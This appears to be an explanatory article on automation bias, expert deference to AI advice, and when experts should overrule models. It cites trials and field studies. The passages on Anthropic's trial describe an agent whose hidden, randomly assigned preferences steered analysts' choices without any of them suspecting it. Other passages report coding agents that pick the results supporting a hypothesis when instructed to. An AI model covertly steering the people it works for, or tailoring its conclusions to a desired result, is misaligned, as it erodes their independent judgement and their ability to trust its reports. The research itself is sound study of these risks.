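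Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals also made physicians less likely to follow correct recommendations. If they did, the gains elsewhere outweighed the loss. That balance could be different with a more accurate assistant, because half of the recommendations here were wrong.

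The physicians also received new evidence, because the traffic light summarised three other models' assessments of each recommendation. The trial therefore tested a second opinion as much as a nudge to think harder. A physician could score well by trusting the light instead of ChatGPT, as long as the light was right.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose showing people the evidence against a system's advice. A risk model could display the bank's lawsuit next to the supplier's low score. They also discuss "reflection machines", programs that ask users questions such as what the system might have overlooked. Both methods aim to make people think before they accept advice, but too many prompts could overload them or become a formality, and neither method suits decisions people must make within seconds. Showing the lawsuit has the advantage of giving the analyst something specific to weigh, and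 a correct score with no evidence against it would attract no extra suspicion.

The physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it, or whether it made them more or less willing to use correct advice. The Greek teachers who were confident with technology deferred more to a harsh AI, which is a reason not to treat familiarity with AI as a safeguard. The accounting errors that Beck's workers missed suggest that training in the subject may help more than general lessons about AI.

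People made fewer errors of commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance, in an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 2000. Accountability for a different part of the task, keeping a moving target in view, did not help. Both kinds of error can happen only when the automation fails, so counting them doesn't show whether accountable people also ignored some correct alerts.

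Accountability can also make people defer to a machine if they have to justify only their disagreements with it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because this lowered their professional risk. Such self-protection differs from automation bias but leads to the same decisions. A manufacturer that asks its analyst to explain every score she rejects should also ask her to explain a sample of those she accepts.

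## Expert deference where there is no right answer

A year after an analyst accepts a bankruptcy score, the manufacturer can find out whether she was right to. Many of her other decisions are never tested this way. Suppose the manufacturer has been paying some suppliers early, hoping that they will deliver on time more often, and asks her whether to extend the scheme. She could measure the share of deliveries that arrive late, or the share of goods by value that arrive late. Counting deliveries is defensible because a missing bolt can stop production as surely as a missing motor, but so is measuring by value, because motors cost more to replace at short notice.

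Such choices can change the result. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 research teams estimated the effect of one policy from the same data. When they had few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points.

Researchers score over-reliance by counting the wrong answers that people accept, so they can't score it when neither option is wrong. They can still measure deference, which means replacing one's own choice with the model's.

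### Measuring deference with a coin flip

Agreement alone is poor evidence of deference, because an analyst and a model may have learned the same textbook methods. Researchers can get round this by randomly setting which of two options, A or B, the model prefers:

effect of the model's preference = share choosing A when the model prefers A − share choosing A when it prefers B

Suppose 100 analysts each work with a model that favours option A for 50 of them and option B for the other 50. If 43 of the first group and 7 of the second choose A, then 43 in each group have agreed with the model, or 86% overall. The share choosing A is 86% in the first group and 14% in the second, so the effect is 72 percentage points. If the model had no influence, agreement would be about 50% even if every analyst preferred A, because the model would favour A only half the time.

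Assuming nobody picks an option just to defy the model, 72 of the 100 choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. This measures the model's influence, but doesn't show whether that influence did harm.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a different standard, the person's own values. Its participants consider everyday dilemmas with three AI advisers built from their value profiles. One adviser matches both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one only the reasons. A manufacturer would find this standard harder to apply, because it would first have to establish its analyst's values and might prefer her to follow the company's.

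### Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a trial that used the coin-flip method. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 analysts work with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code.

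The analysts studied data from an invented farming cooperative, where about 40% of members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. The board would extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices before giving a recommendation. The last column of the table shows how often analysts chose the option their agent preferred.

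| Choice | One option | The other option | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels in the two groups, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members | 81% |

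A separate coin flip set the agent's preference for each choice and for the recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the preference as its own view, raise it at the right moment and argue for it as strongly as the data allowed. They barred the agent from lying, inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position. No analyst suspected that anyone had set the agent's views, according to the German AI news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

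Over the four choices, analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time. The effect was 72 points, with a plausible range of 60 to 83.

In 38 cases the analyst had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, a gap of 53 points when calculated before rounding. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI outlet 新智元, describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's main choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

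The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This is a weakness, but an effect this large is unlikely to result from late changes to the plan. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and its agent was instructed to take a side. The analysts had passed a test on the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A credit analyst with settled views on how to measure risk might keep to their own judgement more often.

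More experience did not reliably protect the analysts in the trial, nor did education, self-rated expertise or distrust of AI, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the smaller data-science study by Ma and colleagues, experts scrutinised the agent's output more often and finished less of the task as a result.

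### How the choices shaped the recommendation

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. The difference is 17 percentage points before rounding, and chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time. Analysts also seemed 23 points more likely to contradict their own estimate when the agent's preference contradicted it, but the evidence for this is weaker still.

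The researchers think that analysts had little room for judgement once they could compare an estimate with the board's threshold. But each of the four earlier choices could move that estimate by several percentage points. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure.

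A purchasing director who reviewed only the analyst's final recommendation would therefore be looking at the step where the agent had the least direct influence. Checking the earlier steps for mistakes wouldn't help much either because, as KIberblick points out, the choices themselves aren't wrong.

### Whether the analysts were persuaded or went along

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately. Of the 50 analysts, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

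Analysts who didn't credit the source of an argument weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. The survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, so someone who found an argument convincing could answer honestly without saying where it came from. By contrast, estate agents in an older experiment described by The Transmitter largely denied being influenced by listing prices that researchers had manipulated, although the prices swayed their valuations as much as they swayed those of students, who admitted the influence.

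Analysts' confidence ratings didn't indicate whether they had deferred to the agent either. Those who followed it on all four choices rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who departed from it at least once rated theirs at 73.

One explanation for this is that the agent persuaded the analysts. It gave honest reasons, which they could repeat later. Some analysts also kept their original view when the agent disagreed.

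Other results suggest that many analysts simply went along with the agent. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view at that point. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who accepted a suggestion without much thought would still need a reason to write down, so repeating the agent's arguments afterwards fits this explanation too.

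The trial can't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its stated preference, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open. A further experiment could have the agent state its preference to some analysts without giving reasons. If they followed it as often as analysts who were given reasons, the arguments probably mattered little.

Even if the agent did persuade the analysts, they mostly heard only one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently. A coin flip decided which option it argued for, and it would have argued just as honestly for the other if the coin had landed the other way.

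Whichever explanation is correct, many organisations that use the same model may make the same choices. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts at different companies each make four choices, with two options each time. If they worked alone and were equally likely to choose either option, they would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both used a model that always preferred the same options, and each followed it 86% of the time, that would rise to about 33%.

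A manufacturer and its bank might then treat their matching analyses as independent support for a conclusion, even though both partly reflect one model's preferences. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI.

### Speed and errors without AI

The researchers also had results from 11 analysts who did not use AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. Six of the 11 made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used it.

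These 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised. They may have differed from the others in skill, effort or familiarity with modern tools. The group is also so small that its 55% error rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it doesn't show how many errors the agent prevented.

If the agent prevents many errors, banning it to protect independent judgement could do more harm than good. An analyst who defers to the agent on a choice between two sound methods may produce a better analysis than one who chooses independently and then makes a coding mistake.

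### Whether coding agents make analyses more alike

A model can prefer the same options each time and still produce different analyses. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex 20 times each, without human guidance, on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random from 73 that had analysed the same data.

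Claude Code tried an average of 53 variations per run, compared with 16 per human team and 18 for Codex. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of analyses by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that appeared in either one. The typical score was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. The paper concludes that Codex matched human diversity, which is hard to reconcile with its higher similarity score.

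Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, as did 30% of Codex's runs and 25% of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, which the agents rarely did.

Claude Code's main analyses put the number of immigrants already in a country and the number of new arrivals into the same equation, which none of the 342 human analyses did. If many organisations adopted such a method from one model, it could become standard practice without anyone having argued for it. The agents' estimates were still close to the human ones on most outcomes.

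These findings are compatible with the 91% from Anthropic's trial, because an agent can try 53 variations and still prefer the same one whenever it has to recommend a single option. Alizadeh and colleagues studied agents working alone, so their results can't show whether people who work with an agent become more alike.

Their other main result is that instructions can change how agents turn estimates into conclusions. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 ordinary runs. When the instructions asked it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration reduced support had little effect on either one's conclusions.

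Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found still more variation in nearly 5,000 automated analyses of three datasets by four language models. Models given the same data and question often disagreed, even among runs that passed an automated check of their methods. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and those that most strongly encouraged the model to find support. A second model can therefore offer useful alternatives, but whoever writes the instructions can also get the conclusion they want.

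### Two planning organisations with the same tool

How an analysis is presented affects how much uncertainty people other than the expert see in it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell on two urban planning organisations in the western US, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation tool that predicts how policies will affect housing, jobs and traffic 20 years ahead. The research drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

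Planners at Ocean presented the simulations in as much detail as possible. They used 3D graphics, emphasised the sophistication of the calculations and spoke about what "will happen". Members of the public became so absorbed in the images that they began to treat these as the real future. They saw little need for planners to interpret something that looked so certain, and the planners lost influence.

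Mountain's planners used simpler charts, left out much of the detail and combined UrbanSim with other tools. They kept discussions about what people wanted for the region separate from the modelling, and limited the public's part in it. Their audiences continued to see the results as rough guides and to rely on the planners' judgement.

Because the comparison covers only two organisations, other differences between them may explain part of the contrast. Planners' greater standing at Mountain does not prove that it made better decisions, since nobody can yet check predictions about a region 20 years from now. Mountain's approach also gave planners more control over what the public saw, and less scrupulous experts could use it to protect their own position.

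The manufacturer's analyst could convey the uncertainty without holding back detail by showing the board how the estimated effect of early payment changes with the choices behind it. She would be making Ocean's mistake if she told them that early payment "will cut late deliveries by 3.5 points".

### Three remedies and what each can fix

One remedy is for analysts to write down their preferred option, with a reason, before they ask the agent. This should help most if analysts tend to go along with the agent because they have no view of their own. But it won't eliminate the agent's influence. Among the analysts in Anthropic's trial who had already stated a preference, the agent's preference still had an effect of 53 points, compared with 72 overall. These analysts had volunteered their views, so the smaller effect may also reflect what sort of people they were.

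Another approach is to have the agent make the best case for each option. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests giving an agent standing instructions to point out choices with no right answer and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This should work better if analysts are open to persuasion than if they accept suggestions without reading the arguments. The trial did not test this approach, and an agent with a preference might argue one side more skilfully.

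The analyst can also have the agent rerun the analysis under the alternative choices to see whether they matter. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions. Suppose the early-payment scheme is worth extending if it cuts late deliveries by at least 3 percentage points, and the analyst's first version shows a cut of 2 points. The table shows how each alternative would change that figure, assuming the changes can be added together.

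| Alternative choice | Change in the estimated cut |
|---|---|
| Measure late goods by value instead of by number of deliveries | +1.5 points |
| Compare changes over time instead of current levels | +1.0 |
| Give larger suppliers more weight | +0.5 |
| Estimate the effect for all suppliers instead of only those in the scheme | −0.5 |

The 16 versions give cuts of between 1.5 and 5 points, and 11 of them reach the threshold. That isn't an 11 in 16 chance that the scheme is worthwhile, because some versions suit the question better than others. The choice of measure matters most. All eight versions that measure late goods by value reach the threshold, but only three of the eight that count deliveries do. If any missing part stops production, counting deliveries is the better measure, and the case for extending the scheme is much weaker than it looks from the total of 11.

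The manufacturer should set the threshold and the preferred measure before it sees the 16 results. Alizadeh and colleagues found that when Claude Code was looking for supportive results, at least 10 of the 12 runs whose plans had no explicit rule for reaching a conclusion supported the hypothesis.

Clear instructions also reduce the influence of an agent's expectations. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent analysed whether an exposure such as alcohol caused disease. How often it reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the task's framing matched or contradicted its expectations. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. More than half of the gap remained, so even an analyst who gives precise instructions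 has reason to check the other versions.

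## When experts should overrule the model

Suppose a manufacturer's risk model gives a supplier only a 5% chance of bankruptcy and recommends renewing its contract, but the manufacturer's analyst has just heard that the supplier's bank is calling in its loan. If the analyst departs from the model, that is called an override. The manufacturer can eventually learn whether the override was right, because whether a supplier will go bankrupt has a right answer, unlike the choice between two sound methods.

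The argument for letting an expert overrule the model on a supplier's risk has four premises: she knows something the model does not, that information bears on the risk, she can tell whether it does, and nothing about her job rewards her for using it badly. If any of these is false, the override may well do harm.

Even when all four are true, the information has to be strong enough to change the decision. If moving the contract costs $1 million and a bankruptcy would cost $5 million, moving pays once the chance of bankruptcy exceeds 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The model's 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so

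likelihood ratio needed = (1/4) ÷ (1/19) = 4.75

Unanswered phone calls, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the estimate to only about 10%, so the analyst should accept the model's recommendation. News of the loan, with a ratio of 10, would raise it to 34% and justify an override, unless the model had already used that news.

### New products at a car-parts retailer

Experts are most likely to know something the model doesn't when it has little data. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at a US car-parts retailer. An AI tool flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, but the merchants who choose the stock rejected more than half of its suggestions. The researchers randomly chose in which stores the company would follow these overrides and in which it would ignore them (George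 Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021). The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products in their growth stage (those new to the market). The overall effect was negative because the great majority of car parts are mature or in decline.

A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, but merchants can ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers see demand before the retailer does. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the tool has plenty of data and a supplier's tip probably adds little.

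*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later trial in which merchants at a spare-parts chain adjusted the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, rather than rejecting its decisions. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation, possibly because the merchants supplied only a view of demand and left the algorithm to work out stock levels. The two trials involved different tasks, though, so they can't show that adjusting inputs is generally better than overriding outputs.

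### Judges who overrule a risk algorithm

Private information is useless if it is unrelated to the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges also saw details that the algorithm didn't use, such as where the defendant lived and a full description of the charges. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime.

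The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. The researchers estimated that the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

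The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the weaker judges' release rate fell by about 12 points after they handled an unrelated case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges showed no such reaction. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

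Sales forecasters have similar trouble. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. Forecasters showed little sign of making good use of information the software lacked, and seemed to respond mostly to irrelevant or weak cues.

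### Knowing when to step in

An expert with relevant information still has to judge when to overrule the model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes research on a car-parts retailer whose managers could overrule a model that recommends what each store should stock. In one product category, they overrode 48% of its recommendations. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38% of all decisions, and justified ones made up the other 10%. The managers were right to follow the model in another 43% of decisions, so they were right 53% of the time overall. In about 10% of decisions, they followed the model when they might have improved on it. These figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

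| | Override probably justified | Override probably not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Manager overrode the model | 10% | 38% |
| Manager followed the model | 10% | 43% |

The managers overrode the model about 50% of the time when an override was justified and 47% of the time when it wasn't. An override was therefore very weak evidence that the model was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of just over 1.

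The researchers themselves are more positive about the managers. They found that overrides improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand, and that managers overrode the model more often for these products. But the managers were not very selective, since the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one.

Uncertain demand is not a reliable reason for overruling the model either. In a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that human changes to AI forecasts helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. The two studies cover different decisions, so a company would have to test which pattern applies to its own.

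Workload and habit also affect when people override. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a system that recommends prices for end-of-season sales at the fashion retailer Zara. A pilot had raised sales revenue by 5.8%, but in the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed only 61% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46%. Many managers still used an old rule of thumb, cutting prices until the stock would sell out, even when higher prices would have brought in more money.

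In the countries with Zara's own stores, managers were 6.8% more likely to override the system for each additional price they had to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to override less when they had more prices to set. Too much work may therefore lead managers at Zara's own stores to override the system carelessly, and franchise managers to accept its prices without enough care.

Zara then showed managers the revenue figure that the system was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect. When Zara also added a reference point, so that managers could tell whether a figure was good, franchise managers followed the system 9.5 percentage points more often.

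### Incentives that distort overrides

Zara's managers earned more when revenue was higher, so pay doesn't explain why they ignored a system that raised revenue. Incentives did matter in the research that FM magazine describes, where managers could override a model that recommended which parts stores should stock. They overrode it about as often for independently owned stores as for the company's own, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. A downward override usually meant not stocking a part the model had recommended. The independent owners were careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy, and by giving in to them, managers often turned down parts that would probably have sold.

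Pressure can also discourage good overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This is probably because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision.

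### Blocking price overrides at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to block harmful overrides while allowing helpful ones at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can lower the price further. They may notice that a style is going out of fashion before this shows in the data. However, they apply the same discount in every country, even where a smaller one would do.

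The researchers ranked overrides by comparing the profit margins that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Their first experiment ran for 15 days in 12 countries and used only overrides from the bottom half of this ranking. Blocking them raised prices by about 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is large partly because some of these products had been selling at a loss.

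The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect on products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Better half of the ranking | −51% | −32% |
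| Worse half of the ranking | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |

Managers had repriced only about 7% of the range, so revenue across all products fell by about 4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the better half of the overrides had been making money. Two weeks is too short to show what happened to the stock left unsold at the higher prices.

A filter like this can wrongly reject overrides based on the manager's private information, because its forecasts lack that information. If the manufacturer used its risk model to screen the analyst's overrides, it would reject the one about the bank loan because the model had no data on the loan. The filter probably worked at Zalando because the managers' main weakness was using one discount everywhere, which the forecasts could reveal.

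### A child-protection score that leaves out the current allegation

Experts can more easily judge when to overrule a model if they know exactly what information it lacks. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied teams of social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years, mainly from the family's past contact with child protection services. It didn't use the new allegation, because the text wasn't on the state's servers. The workers knew this and had just heard the allegation read out.

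They could therefore predict how the score might mislead them. A child with no history might score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate. Another might score high because of the family's long record, even though nothing in the new report counted as abuse.

For 17 months, the researchers randomly varied whether teams could see the scores of the 4,681 children in the trial. Hospital admissions for injuries were later 21% lower among children whose teams could see the scores. These teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not carry out more investigations overall or simply pick the children with high scores. Their notes suggest they spent more of the discussion on what had changed in the family.

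A broader index of harm also improved, though the change was barely statistically significant. No team had to follow the algorithm, so the finding that workers with the score would beat the algorithm alone depends on simulations. The trial also can't show whether a score that included the allegation would have worked better.

Giving experts a score and leaving the decision to them does not always help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores for judges. Judges who were given scores followed 70% of the recommendations but made about as many mistakes as judges who had none.

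### Why an override rate says little

Managers often want to know how many of a model's recommendations their experts reject, because this is the easiest thing to count. Suppose four analysts each review 100 yes-or-no predictions from a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Analyst | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 5 | 90% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 12 | 76% |
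| C | 20 | 4 | 16 | 68% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 85% |

Analysts A, B and C have the same override rate, but only A improves on the model. C finds no more errors than picking 20 predictions at random would, since a fifth of those would be wrong. B finds twice as many errors as chance would but still makes the results worse. If overriding a correct prediction does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, more than half of an expert's overrides must be right for the overrides to improve results.

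The better and weaker groups of bail judges also overrode the algorithm at similar rates. A high override rate can still be a warning sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, Zara managers who more often departed from the system brought in less revenue. Neither result shows which overrides a company should have kept.

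The override rate also depends on both what experts know and how cautious they are. An analyst who drops suppliers at a 10% risk instead of 20% will override more renewals even if she agrees with every score. The bail study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

### How to audit overrides

An audit starts with a record of every case, including those in which the analyst accepted the model's recommendation. For each case, the manufacturer should log the model's output, the estimate the analyst made before seeing it, the final decision and, if she overrode the model, her reason. She should write the reason down before anyone knows the outcome. *Against your better judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, found that many organisations would forecast better if they required written reasons for adjustments and checked the results.

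If analysts record why they overrode the model, the auditor can check whether they are right more often when they cite a specific, dated event, such as the bank calling in a loan, than when they cite a general impression. The auditor should score both the analyst's and the model's judgements against the outcome, in money where possible, because Kesavan and colleagues found that better forecasts do not always increase profits.

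An audit can fail when the decision itself hides the outcome, as when a lender refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Angelova and colleagues tried the most and least favourable assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this range by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. A company can create a similar comparison by ignoring a random share of its experts' overrides, as the car-parts retailer did. This is sensible for decisions about stocking spark plugs, but not when an analyst expects a sole supplier to fail.

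Luck is the remaining problem. If an analyst's overrides each have an even chance of being right, she will still get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13% of the time. Among 60 such analysts, about eight would have a record that good. One correction moves each person's record towards the group's average:

adjusted share = (right overrides + *k* × average share) ÷ (all overrides + *k*)

The number *k* should be larger when experts differ less in real skill. With an average of 50% and a *k* of 20, a record of 13 out of 20 falls from 65% to 57.5%, while a record of 130 out of 200, also 65%, falls only to about 64%.

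The bail data contained about 600 cases per judge, and the researchers still considered their estimates too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably. A manufacturer whose analysts each make five overrides a year cannot rank the analysts, but it can pool their overrides and learn which reasons for overriding tend to be sound.

The log also helps the model's developers. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from the consultancy Charles River Associates, points out that managers who override prices change the sales data that a pricing algorithm learns from. Developers need to know which sales followed an override, or they may train the algorithm on the managers' mistakes.

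### How the skill to override can decay

Even an expert's good record may not last, because an expert who relies on a model gets less practice at judging without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in some examinations but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

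The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and the doctors were experienced. But the researchers compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may just have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. A few weeks without it might have restored their performance.

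Later evidence concerns people who are still learning a skill. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code. The trial covered a single session, so it doesn't show that experienced staff forget what they know, but it does suggest that a new analyst who starts out with the risk model may never learn to spot its mistakes.

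For managers, there is so far more theory than data. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a paper by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues on "epistemic de-skilling", the gradual loss of knowledge and judgement in people who hand too much of their thinking to AI. The researchers expect this mainly where managers are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. They expect AI to sharpen judgement where managers have to justify their decisions, because those managers must work out for themselves what the AI can't explain. The announcement reports no measurements of either effect.

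The manufacturer could check for such a decline by having its analyst assess a random tenth of suppliers without the model and tracking her accuracy from year to year. These assessments would also keep her in practice.

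## Dividing authority between experts and models

An organisation that lets its experts overrule a model must also decide when and how they may do so. The table describes five arrangements the manufacturer could use to review its suppliers, and what each assumes.

| Arrangement | Relative accuracy | Overlap in evidence | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model advises and the analyst decides | The analyst can tell good advice from bad | She can allow for the evidence they share | Every case can wait for her |
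| The model decides unless the analyst vetoes it | The model is usually better, and she can recognise the exceptions | She has some evidence that the model lacks | Decisions can wait long enough for a veto |
| The model decides some cases and the analyst decides the rest | Each is better at a type of case that the manufacturer can identify beforehand | Overlap does no harm, because only one of them judges each case | Only the analyst's cases have to wait |
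| A formula combines their independent judgements | Both add something, and past results show how much weight each deserves | Overlap is low, or the formula allows for it | Every case can wait for her |
| The model decides and people audit a sample | The model is at least as good as the analyst in nearly all cases | Auditors have evidence from outside the model | Waiting costs more than correcting mistakes later |

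### Vetoes and audits

A veto can have opposite effects, depending on whether it lets the analyst block renewals that the model approves or keep suppliers that the model would drop. In the earlier example, she warned about 60% of the suppliers that failed, and the model gave high scores to 80% of them. Each also flagged 20% of the suppliers that survived. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 suppliers, of which 100 fail. It assumes that her warnings and the model's scores are independent, that dropping a supplier costs $1 million and that keeping one that fails costs $5 million.

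| Analyst's power | Failing suppliers dropped | Sound suppliers dropped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | $360 million |
| Block renewals | 92 of 100 | 324 of 900 | $456 million |
| Rescue suppliers | 48 of 100 | 36 of 900 | $344 million |

At these costs, the power to rescue suppliers saves a little money, but the power to block renewals wastes a lot. The power to block them would be better than no veto only if each bankruptcy cost more than $13 million.

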